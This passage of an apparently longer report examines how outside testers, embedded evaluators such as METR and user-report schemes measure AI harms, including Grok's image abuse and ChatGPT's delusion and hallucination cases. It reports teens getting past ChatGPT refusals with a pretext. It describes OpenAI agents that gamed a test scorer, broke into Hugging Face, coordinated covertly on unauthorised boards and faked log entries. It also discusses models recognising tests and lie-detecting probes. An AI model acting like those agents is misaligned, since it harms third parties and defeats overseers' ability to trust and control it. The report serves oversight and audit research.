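Other figures changed as people repeated them. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, while Lawfare, a legal affairs site, gives 6,700 requests an hour. The hourly figure fits the later samples far better. AI Forensics also became less precise about its own findings. Bouchaud had collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok for any reason, at least a quarter of them requests for images.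 A later policy brief, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes all 50,000 as requests for images. The brief also states that 83 percent of requesters appeared male, although the original figure covered only the roughly 30 percent whose profile picture showed a face.

*Grok’d*, by CIR, a non-profit that investigates online abuse, analysed 1,625 abusive requests and found that 72 percent concerned images of women. This is useful evidence about who was targeted, but it cannot show how common abuse was, because the researchers started with abusive requests rather than a random sample.

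### Restrictions, blocks and investigations

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added further restrictions after British prime minister Keir Starmer called the situation disgusting and shameful. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

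CCDH published its estimate of three million on 22 January, after X had acted and Ofcom had begun its investigation, so the estimate cannot have caused either. It did help people grasp the scale afterwards, and the New York Times article was among the documents for a hearing in the US House of Representatives on 4 February. The AI Forensics data were available earlier, but press reports and victims' own complaints were circulating at the same time, and nobody can separate the effect of the data from theirs.

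Volunteers could copy most of Bouchaud's method if the platform lets them collect the posts. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into this kind of abuse. Samples that may contain sexual images of children also need handling that an open newswire cannot provide. Bouchaud described the worst outputs but did not publish them.

### Accounts posing as teenagers

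CCDH could not sample private conversations, so it used test accounts for an earlier study of ChatGPT, *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025. Staff posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. ChatGPT often gave warnings, but in many cases it then gave detailed and personalised advice. When it refused, staff could sometimes get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. CCDH also repeated its 60 prompts to collect 1,200 answers, and judged 53 percent of them harmful. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations.

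The 53 percent figure describes answers to 60 prompts that CCDH chose because they were dangerous. The share of teenagers' conversations that go wrong must be far lower, since most teenagers mostly ask about other things. The study is better evidence about safeguards. A refusal offers little protection if a child can get past it by mentioning a school presentation, however rarely children try this.

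### Whether testers provoke the failures

Companies can fairly object that testers deliberately look for failures and find ones that ordinary users would never encounter. This is truer of some studies than others.

This objection does not apply to the Grok samples, because Bouchaud and CCDH did not prompt Grok. It applies partly to the news study. The broadcasters took their questions from real searches and did not try to trick the assistants, but they told each assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few people do. Many of the broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies off their websites. An ordinary user might therefore have received quite different answers, though not necessarily better ones.

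The Stanford team measured how deliberately flawed questions affect models' scores. For four days it took questions about American and Canadian news and changed one detail in each, such as who had made a remark. Four leading models had scored between 88 and 96 percent on the sound questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 fell to 70 percent and GPT-5 to 19 percent. People do misremember the news, so some users would encounter these failures, but the study could not establish how many.

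The proportion of questions that contain a mistake can change an assistant's overall accuracy considerably. An assistant that is right 90 percent of the time on sound questions and 19 percent on flawed ones would be right about 86 percent of the time overall if one question in twenty were flawed, but about 76 percent if one in five were. The developer can estimate this proportion from its logs, but outsiders usually cannot.

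Loaded questions do not always make chatbots fail. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard put such questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the error. Publishing good results like this one will make a group more believable when it reports failures.

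A single provoked failure is enough to disprove a company's claim that its product never does something. But reporting provoked failures as a rate is misleading if testers don't describe how they chose the prompts. They can avoid this by running two sets of prompts, one drawn from ordinary use and the other designed to break the product, and reporting the results separately.

### Measuring change after publication

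Few outside testers later check whether their work made any difference. The classic exception is *Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. It followed up a 2018 study in which Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products of IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

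Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test again in August 2018, about seven months after the original audit. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent.

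The contrast suggests that being named in public pushed the first three companies to improve. It is not proof, because Amazon's and Kairos's products were not tested in the first round and may have been improving too. A company could also tune its software to a published set of photographs without making it much better for everyone else. Testers can guard against this by keeping some of their material secret for the second round.

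The BBC made a similar before-and-after measurement for news. Its journalists found significant problems in 51 percent of 362 answers in the first round and 37 percent of 237 answers six months later. The 14-point fall is larger than chance would normally produce with samples of that size, and it is more impressive than it looks because the first round used business or paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. But the questions changed between the rounds, and the companies were updating their products anyway, so the BBC cannot claim credit for the improvement.

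AI Forensics measured Grok's output on X a second time within two weeks, and reported that the share it was tracking had fallen below 10 percent by 13–14 January. It took this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. Grok's separate website and app, however, could still produce far more explicit images, including full nudity. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also noted that the app reportedly still undressed pictures of real people after X's restrictions of 14 January. Unlike X, where anyone could count the images, the website and app have no public feed to sample.

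## What testers without inside access cannot see

Outsiders cannot find out many facts about AI systems, such as how many images people make on Grok's own website. People who can only send questions and read answers can measure bias almost as well as people with inside access, but they struggle to tell whether a developer or a model is deceiving them, and they cannot see the company's records. METR and a few other outside groups now see some of those records and have found things that volunteers could not have. However, they work on terms that the developers accepted, which usually let the company remove evidence before publication.

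### What deeper access is worth

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from three resources: access to the model, the number of queries and computing power. For each of three auditing tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They then varied each resource and recorded how well the probe did. At the lowest level of access, the probe could use only the model's answers. At higher levels it could also use the numerical scores behind them, and then the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between a question and an answer.

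In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model gave one group an average score of 0.60 and another 0.52, the gap would be 0.08. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes, and the probe based each estimate on between 4 and 100 answers. Extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes, and extra computing power cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so anyone who collects enough of them has nearly everything they need to estimate it. This favors volunteers, who can run paired-prompt tests without asking a company for anything.

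In the second task, a dishonest developer responds to the auditor's query with the model's answer to a different one. For example, when an auditor asks about an applicant the model would reject, a lender might send back the decision on a similar applicant whom the model approved. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, which here means the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen fake answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

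Probes given only the answers scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how much computing power they used. Access to the numerical score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layers together added about 0.11 more. Even an auditor with full access would therefore have averaged only about 0.69 and would often have been fooled.

A developer can swap answers only if it knows which queries come from an auditor. An invited auditor is easy to recognise, but a volunteer with an ordinary account looks much like any other customer. The experiment did not measure this advantage. The same advantage applies where the model itself might behave better when tested, because questions that resemble everyday use are less likely to reveal a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

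The third task was to detect lies, and it used four existing language models in place of specially trained ones. A hidden instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probes learned from between 100 and 3,000 transcripts, with these average AUROC scores:

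| Transcripts | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Reading one hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than adding 2,900 transcripts did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The benefit of access also varied between models. Probes that read only the replies reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule about access that suits one model could be wrong for another.

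The detectors did much worse on new kinds of lies, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something when a user has announced a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, the detectors for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra training examples often made things worse, probably because the probes had learned features specific to one kind of lie. For now, inside access gives testers a good detector only for the kinds of lies that have already been collected and labelled.

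The experiments were also simpler than a real audit. The models in the first two tasks took just five inputs, and some of the published charts show the best of 64 runs, which overstates how well the probes typically performed. The probes learned from thousands of correctly labelled examples, which real auditors don't have, since a group testing ChatGPT doesn't know in advance which replies are lies. But a better method might reveal more with the same access, and volunteers could try to find one because anyone can download the four language models.

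An earlier contest also suggests that access matters for finding deception. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues staged an auditing game in which teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. Goyal and colleagues recount that a team with the model's weights and training data found it, and the team that could only send queries did not. One game with a few teams proves little about outsiders in general, and it does not show whether the weights or the training data mattered. It does show that capable people can question a model at length and miss something important.

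### Records that no query can reach

These experiments compared ways of examining a model. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to logs and internal documents, but did not test this. Those records contain much of what the public might want to know about an AI system.

Logs record what a system did when no outsider was watching. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR's investigators had OpenAI's logs and found that roughly 700 agents had taken part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They also found that the attackers belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another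 but had found a way to exchange messages.

The logs included the agents' written reasoning, which suggested a motive. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face could not have learned their motive from its own servers.

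Outsiders also lack the denominator, the total number of uses or users, which they need to turn a count of harms into a rate.

Companies can also change a product without telling anyone. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. Outsiders can notice a change by asking the same questions every day, as Full Fact did, but they can't tell whether a new model, a new filter or a new hidden instruction caused it. If the company says it has fixed the fault, outsiders can check whether the answers have improved, but not what the company did.

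Training data is a partial exception. Goyal and colleagues note that people have extracted training data from models through ordinary queries, and cite work on recovering books from commercial models. A tester can sometimes prove this way that a model was trained on a particular text, but failing to recover a text doesn't prove that the developer left it out.

No prompt will reveal that an employee raised an alarm, and readers of a system card cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Interviews with staff sometimes help. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and according to a footnote in its report, more than one of them said that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Nine days after METR published this, the Nightingale team released the messages from the German wiki, which it had found by searching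 the web. Agents had begun posting there on 24 May, and the wiki may well have been one of those boards.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's team in the Hugging Face case acted as an embedded evaluator, an outside body that a developer lets inspect more than the public can, on terms the developer agrees to. On 29 July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

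The agreement excluded some of the questions that matter most to the public. The team was not to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies would be effective. Agents also went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was out of scope too.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually provided another 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. It chose these with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To see what was still missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written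 them. It concluded that it had slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Any group that receives records from a company could use the same check if it has a second set of records to compare them with.

METR had described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need shortly before the review began, and The Decoder summarised its requests. OpenAI met about half of them:

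| What METR wanted | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model that was most involved |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, as training was out of scope |

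OpenAI said the first gap arose because it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant nobody could rerun the model to test an explanation of what it had done.

The evidence was hard to read even with inside access. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Copies of Sol had taken part in the cheating, and METR could not rule out that the model lied in its analysis. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the Sol agent that summarised this did not make clear that it was deceptive. Agents had also faked some entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though METR found only small and obvious fakes. The reading used roughly $400,000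 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and a volunteer group could not have afforded it even with leaked files.

The terms also affected what METR published. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

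OpenAI published its own account on the same day, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreement, but a reader could easily have assumed that one report confirmed the other.

### Evidence that changed an evaluator's mind

A review published in October shows how much public evidence can differ from private evidence. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that misaligned models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to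 cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Some examples appeared only in the internal version of the report, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A volunteer who had read the whole public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, and testing Claude would not have corrected that. The public now knows from the review that the hidden evidence is less favourable, but still cannot examine it.

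The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they too depended on the examples Anthropic had chosen to include. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

Anthropic used its powers more heavily the following month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help competitors. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is good practice for any auditor who has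 to accept redactions, because readers at least learn how much of the argument they are taking on trust.

METR also disagreed with its host in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

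### Access that a company can withdraw

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. The state backs bank supervisors, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

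METR lends this criticism some support in a footnote to the Hugging Face report, where it writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. It knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its substantive claims, and few auditors are this candid. Even so, a counter-auditor would not have had to consider a company's future cooperation when deciding how firmly to word a finding.

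Defenders of the arrangement have several answers. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them, so public disclosure alone cannot show whether a company is telling the truth. METR takes no payment from OpenAI for such work, apart from the computing credits. It considers the Hugging Face review an excellent precedent, and OpenAI's willingness to provide more data when asked supports that view. Access can also help before an evaluator has read anything, since staff found the fourth break-in described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) while gathering files for METR.

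The terms have improved as well. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools as its own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This answers part of the criticism Gyges published a month before the announcement. Anthropic can no longer suppress a conclusion it dislikes, but it can still remove much of the evidence, as the November redactions show.

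METR's public disagreements are the best evidence that dependence has not silenced it. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, it published its original and updated reviews with an appendix on the differences between them. But the published reviews are a biased sample, because the public might never have heard of a review that a company vetoed under the older terms. METR has also agreed so far that the catastrophic risk was low, so nobody yet knows how a company would treat an evaluator who concluded that the risk was high and that the company should withdraw a profitable model.

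Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that would reduce this dependence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, but they concede that the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which do this kind of work and would benefit from more of it, so their admission that even well-placed auditors can be deceived is more convincing.

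A volunteer group has little chance of getting this kind of access. EU law gives some researchers rights to data from large platforms, but elsewhere outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to release. But if a group's tests show a repeatable fault, it could publish the result and ask an embedded evaluator to check the logs for how often the fault occurs and when staff first noticed it. The company might redact the number, though an evaluator with METR's terms could still tell the public whether the problem was worse than the outside evidence suggested.

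## Harm reports collected from users

Users see how a chatbot behaves in private, so their reports can reveal harms that outside testers never thought to look for. One bad experience may be a fluke, but many similar reports about one system suggest a fault in it. Reports are much weaker evidence of what caused a harm, or of how common it is, because most people who suffer it probably tell nobody. Most public collections rely on news stories or court rulings instead of users' own accounts, and some contain plain mistakes.

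In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and complaints began to appear online. The new version flattered people, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that the quick withdrawal was partly luck. The flattery seemed to affect everyone and made funny screenshots, so the complaints spread on Twitter until the company noticed. Complaints about a fault that harms only a few people, or that makes dull reading, would probably not spread like that.

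### How reports become evidence

Dai and colleagues propose an alternative called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences with it, an administrator pools the reports as they arrive, and certain patterns trigger action.

People other than users can also report harm. Patients could report the software that takes notes for their doctor, and relatives could report a chatbot that a family member uses. Relatives' reports matter most when a chatbot reinforces a delusion, because the person who has the delusion is unlikely to see anything wrong.

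A report may contain as little as the person's age and sex or as much as a full transcript. A transcript lets others try to reproduce the fault, but some harms build up over weeks and need a longer account. If the form takes too much effort, people will not fill it in.

An administrator who is looking for a known harm, such as unfair loan refusals, can run a statistical test each time a report arrives. An administrator who doesn't know what to expect can sort written comments by topic and see what turns up, which may reveal surprises but gives weaker proof. Dai and colleagues describe four possible schemes, of which only the vaccine system is in full operation:

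| System | Who reports | What they record | Pattern that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines (the US system VAERS) | Patients, health workers, manufacturers | Vaccine, side effect, age and sex | A side effect appears unusually often | Further research, public notice |
| A bank's loan algorithm | Applicants | Personal details, suspected discrimination | One group suffers more harm than others | Evidence for a lawsuit |
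| An AI note-taker for doctors | Health workers | Comments, the draft and later edits | A medically important type of error | Feedback to the maker, advice to staff |
| ChatGPT | Users | Transcript and comments | Widespread dangerous behaviour | Return to an earlier version |

Collecting reports achieves little unless somebody analyses them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. Customers get answers, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing the complaints as a whole, although academics have found worrying trends in them. Officials monitor VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccine side effects, for problems that appear more often than expected, and they have discovered several real side effects this way.

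A developer that runs the reporting scheme itself knows when it changed the product and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. A volunteer group running the scheme can take its findings to the press or to court, but would know almost nothing beyond what the reports contain. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

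### When one group files more than its share

A companion paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), gives a method for using reports to find out whether a system harms some groups more than others. The method divides a group's share of the reports by its share of users. A group that makes up 10 percent of users and files 25 percent of reports has a ratio of 2.5.

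It is tempting to conclude that the group suffers harm at 2.5 times the average rate. This is true only if harmed people in the group are as likely to report as harmed people elsewhere. Imagine a product with 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 belong to the group. The administrator receives 1,000 reports, 250 of them from the group, and every report is true and comes from a different person. The number of harmed people then depends on how many of them reported:

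| Harmed people who report | Harmed in the group | Harmed among other users | Group's rate compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in the group, 10% elsewhere | 2,500 (25%) | 7,500 (8.3%) | 2.5 times |
| 30% in the group, 10% elsewhere | 833 (8.3%) | 7,500 (8.3%) | The same |
| 5% in the group, 10% elsewhere | 5,000 (50%) | 7,500 (8.3%) | 4 times |

The administrator would receive the same reports in all three cases. If the group's members are three times as ready to complain, the system may be treating everyone alike. If they are half as ready, perhaps because they distrust whoever runs the scheme, the ratio understates the harm to them.

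The general rule is

relative risk = reporting ratio ÷ relative readiness to report

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative readiness is the group's number of reports per harmed person divided by the number for all users. In the second row of the table, the group files 0.30 reports per harmed person and users as a whole file 0.12, so the relative readiness is 2.5 and the relative risk is 1.

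An auditor can draw a conclusion without knowing exactly how ready a group is to report harm, if there is good reason to think that readiness is below some limit. Dai and colleagues give the example of a group with a ratio of at least 1.75. If no group is more than 1.25 times as ready to report as the average, this group's rate of harm must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. With a ratio of 2.5 and the same limit, the rate would be at least twice the average. The limit can't be worked out from the reports alone, but a survey could estimate it by asking a random sample of users whether they had suffered the harm and whether they had reported it.

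The auditor also has to know the group's share of users. Government figures provide this for vaccines, but volunteers would need a survey or the developer's help to learn who uses a commercial chatbot.

Small numbers also cause false alarms. If a group makes up 10 percent of users and suffers no extra harm, it would still file five or more of 20 reports by chance about once in 23 times. Checking many groups after every new report makes false alarms more common, so Dai and colleagues use tests designed for continual checking, which require stronger evidence when there are more groups.

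They tried these tests on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. The slowest version would have flagged them on 20 April, before published studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. But the researchers had an advantage because they already knew which side effect to look for.

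A second trial used real American mortgage applications from 2019 and simulated which rejected applicants would complain. At its most sensitive setting, the test that performed best overall needed about 400 to 640 reports on average to flag a group. The groups it flagged first had been refused loans despite healthy finances at about 1.7 times the average rate. When the simulation made people with weak finances the most likely to complain, groups were flagged sooner, but they tended to be groups that had suffered less.

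### Silent users and busy ones

Even people who do the same job differ greatly in how readily they report. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers doctors at a large American hospital system who used an AI scribe, which turns the conversation at an appointment into draft notes. Over 16 months, 470 doctors used one company's scribe in 50,123 appointments and could comment on each draft. Of the 470, 415 never sent a written comment. The other 55 sent 467 comments, 151 of which came from one doctor.

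After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, 18.5 percent of the remaining comments concerned medication errors, such as a wrong dose or a misspelt drug name. This percentage doesn't measure how many notes had such errors. The 72 medication comments amount to only 0.14 percent of appointments, but the true error rate could be much higher because doctors can correct a draft without reporting the error.

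Another 17.2 percent concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist sent so many comments. That does not mean the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signs that safety problems exist, and say that measuring the risk will take other data. A group that publishes such totals should also state how many people filed the reports, so that readers can tell when one person may account for many of them.

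### Emotional reliance and delusion

People also describe their experiences without filling in any form. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts written on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. It used software to sort the posts by topic and tracked how often each topic came up. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to rise almost as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

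The researchers then replayed the posts in order, as if monitoring the forum live. Their method would have raised an alert by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the emotional effects of its product. This is good evidence that outsiders can spot such a trend early. However, nobody was running the monitor at the time, and OpenAI may have seen the same trend in its own logs.

The posts do not prove that GPT-4o caused the change. OpenAI launched other features around the same time, Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general public, and people post only what they think is worth posting. About 20 percent of posts about therapy but not companionship included a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8 percent of all posts.

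Usage figures can make a problem look smaller than it is, because a habit that accounts for few messages can still matter a great deal to the people who have it. Dai and colleagues cite research that put companionship and social or emotional issues at 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages. But when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30.5 percent of that week's complaints about the new model on the forum involved emotional engagement.

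In spring 2025, other Reddit threads described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have fed spiritual delusions, often over weeks of conversation. Rolling Stone and the New York Times reported similar cases. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that OpenAI responded less decisively to these reports than to the flattery problem partly because they were individual stories that nobody had compiled. They accept that delusions were also harder to fix, since the company could not simply withdraw an update.

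The Human Line Project collects accounts of delusion and distress linked to chatbots. Gathering these accounts in one place can show that people who never met went through the same stages. A tester who sends single prompts would miss this pattern, because these problems develop over long conversations.

User reports cannot establish how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether a chatbot caused any particular one. Somebody at the start of a manic episode may talk to a chatbot far more than usual, and the chatbot may then make the episode worse. Press coverage will also bring in more reports even if the harm has not become more common. Complete, dated transcripts are the most useful addition, because they can show whether the chatbot introduced a false belief or only agreed with it. Researchers have begun to study such cases in transcripts that users donate.

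### Invented citations in court

Court rulings are firmer evidence than users' accounts, because a judge has usually looked into the facts. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who has taught legal data analysis in Paris, started *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list of rulings about material that AI systems made up. Most involve citations of cases that do not exist. Charlotin generally includes a ruling only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on made-up material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. At his discretion, he also includes some rulings in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI.

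Charlotin's list of hallucinations in legal filings had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds cases through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction, and covers the United States best because US court records are easier to obtain. One of the earliest cases is *Mata v. Avianca* from June 2023, in which lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented, and the judge fined them $5,000.

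The list showed how often chatbots' fabrications reached the courts and what happened to the people responsible. Charlotin had found little data on this, although developers had already warned that chatbots make things up.

The number of new cases has fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, but part of the fall may not be real. The list grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, while the quarterly figures imply only about 700 for that period. The rest were probably older rulings that Charlotin found late, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise for the same reason. Judges can also spot an invented case more easily than a real one that a chatbot has misdescribed, so the count would fall if the errors became subtler.

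Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a separate British list. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) considers the problem still significant, whereas Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. The lists cannot show who is right, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI.

Lee provisionally classifies 64 percent of the British entries as involving people who represented themselves, and 18 percent as involving lawyers or law firms. These percentages have the same weakness as the reporting ratio, and Lee states that they do not establish comparative rates. To conclude that unrepresented people make more of these errors, we would need to know their share of all filings and whether judges check all filings equally closely. Lee also warns that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly,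 and that the entries in the total may not all be separate judgments. Any group that publishes allegations could usefully copy these warnings.

Such lists are of little use for comparing developers. A Social Science Space analysis of court incidents up to mid-December 2025 found that the model was not identified in most of them. The software is also only part of the cause, since the person who filed the document failed to check it.

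Tests are better for estimating an error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time even though they look up documents before answering. Charlotin's list instead shows what happened when nobody caught the mistake before it reached a judge.

### Catalogues built from the news

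An incident database is a public catalogue of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, takes submissions from the public and groups news reports of the same event under one number. Its entries can involve any AI system and are usually newsworthy events, so the database is a poor guide to everyday faults in a single product.

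The AI Incident Database's *large language model developers* page includes incident 1375, a number that suggests the database holds well over a thousand cases. The entry contains 45 reports about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the suspect's earlier chats about gun violence, and the company had banned the account without alerting the police. OpenAI said the chats had not shown a credible and imminent threat.

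The public learned of OpenAI's reasoning from the company itself after the shooting, not from the entry. The database makes the case easy to find and compare with others, but it cannot show whether the chats contributed to the attack or whether a warning would have prevented it.

Automation can introduce new errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories about AI and publishes AI-generated summaries of them. OpenAI's agents began taking over the German wiki in May 2026, and at least three of the monitor's entries describe the takeover. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates it to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no date, adds the Hugging Face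 break-in and seems to place all 18,000 of the agents' messages on that one wiki.

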